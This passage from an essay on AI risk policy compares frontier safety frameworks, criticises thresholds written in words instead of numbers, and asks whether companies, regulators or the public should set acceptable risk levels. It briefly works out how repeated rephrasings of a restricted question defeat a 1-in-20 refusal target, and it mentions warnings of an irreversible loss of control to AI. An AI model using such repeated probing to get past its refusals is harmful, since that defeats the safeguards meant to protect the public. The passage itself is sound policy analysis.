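Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative limit on risk. Newer versions of the policies, dated up to April 2026 and quoted by Anterola and colleagues, still describe thresholds in words. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure for that harm.

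Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework in August 2025 that aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. This target limits a model's behavior in a test, and meeting it reveals little about the chance of a disaster. At a rate of 1 in 20, someone who tries 14 versions of a question has a better than even chance of getting an answer, if the attempts are independent.

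Thresholds defined in words leave room for argument after the results are in. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns significant help with new chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026, the company wrote that, read literally, the threshold covers help that many models already provide. It said that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. The revision may be sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it clarifies the standard or loosens it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyzes the risk.

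Differences between policies can also lead companies to treat similar models differently. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having high cyber capability, which triggered extra safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organizations, although no published threshold required it to.

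### Who should set the level?

The companies know the most about their systems, but they also profit from releasing them and face pressure from each other. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports Russell as saying that the chief executives are frightened but can't slow down alone, because their investors would replace them. A limit that one company sets for itself will therefore tend to move towards whatever its competitors accept. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies may have to set risk thresholds for now, but that regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so.

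Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, has called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, which would certify AI systems before release. Such an agency would need a numerical risk limit, or at least a standard of evidence, to decide which systems to certify. After a wave of warnings from researchers in September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That assessment could justify urgent action, but it is too imprecise to serve as a certification standard.

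Public opinion might help set the acceptable level of risk, since the public would bear it. But large surveys have mostly covered rules and speed, and seldom probabilities. In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a Future of Life Institute survey that year, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

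These results show support for strict rules, but not whether people want a limit of one in a million or one in a billion. "Proven safe" might mean either to respondents. Asking directly for an acceptable probability might not solve this, because most people have no practical sense of such small numbers. A better survey might describe consequences, such as the expected number of deaths at each limit and the medical benefits that a delay would postpone. It might also test whether people give consistent answers when the same risk is expressed in different units.

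Britain's regulators published their limits with reasons, compared them with familiar risks and invited criticism, but never put them to a vote. Someone could do the same for AI, but Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body can enforce a threshold shared by all companies. They think the EU's code or a successor to SB 53 could eventually provide such a threshold.
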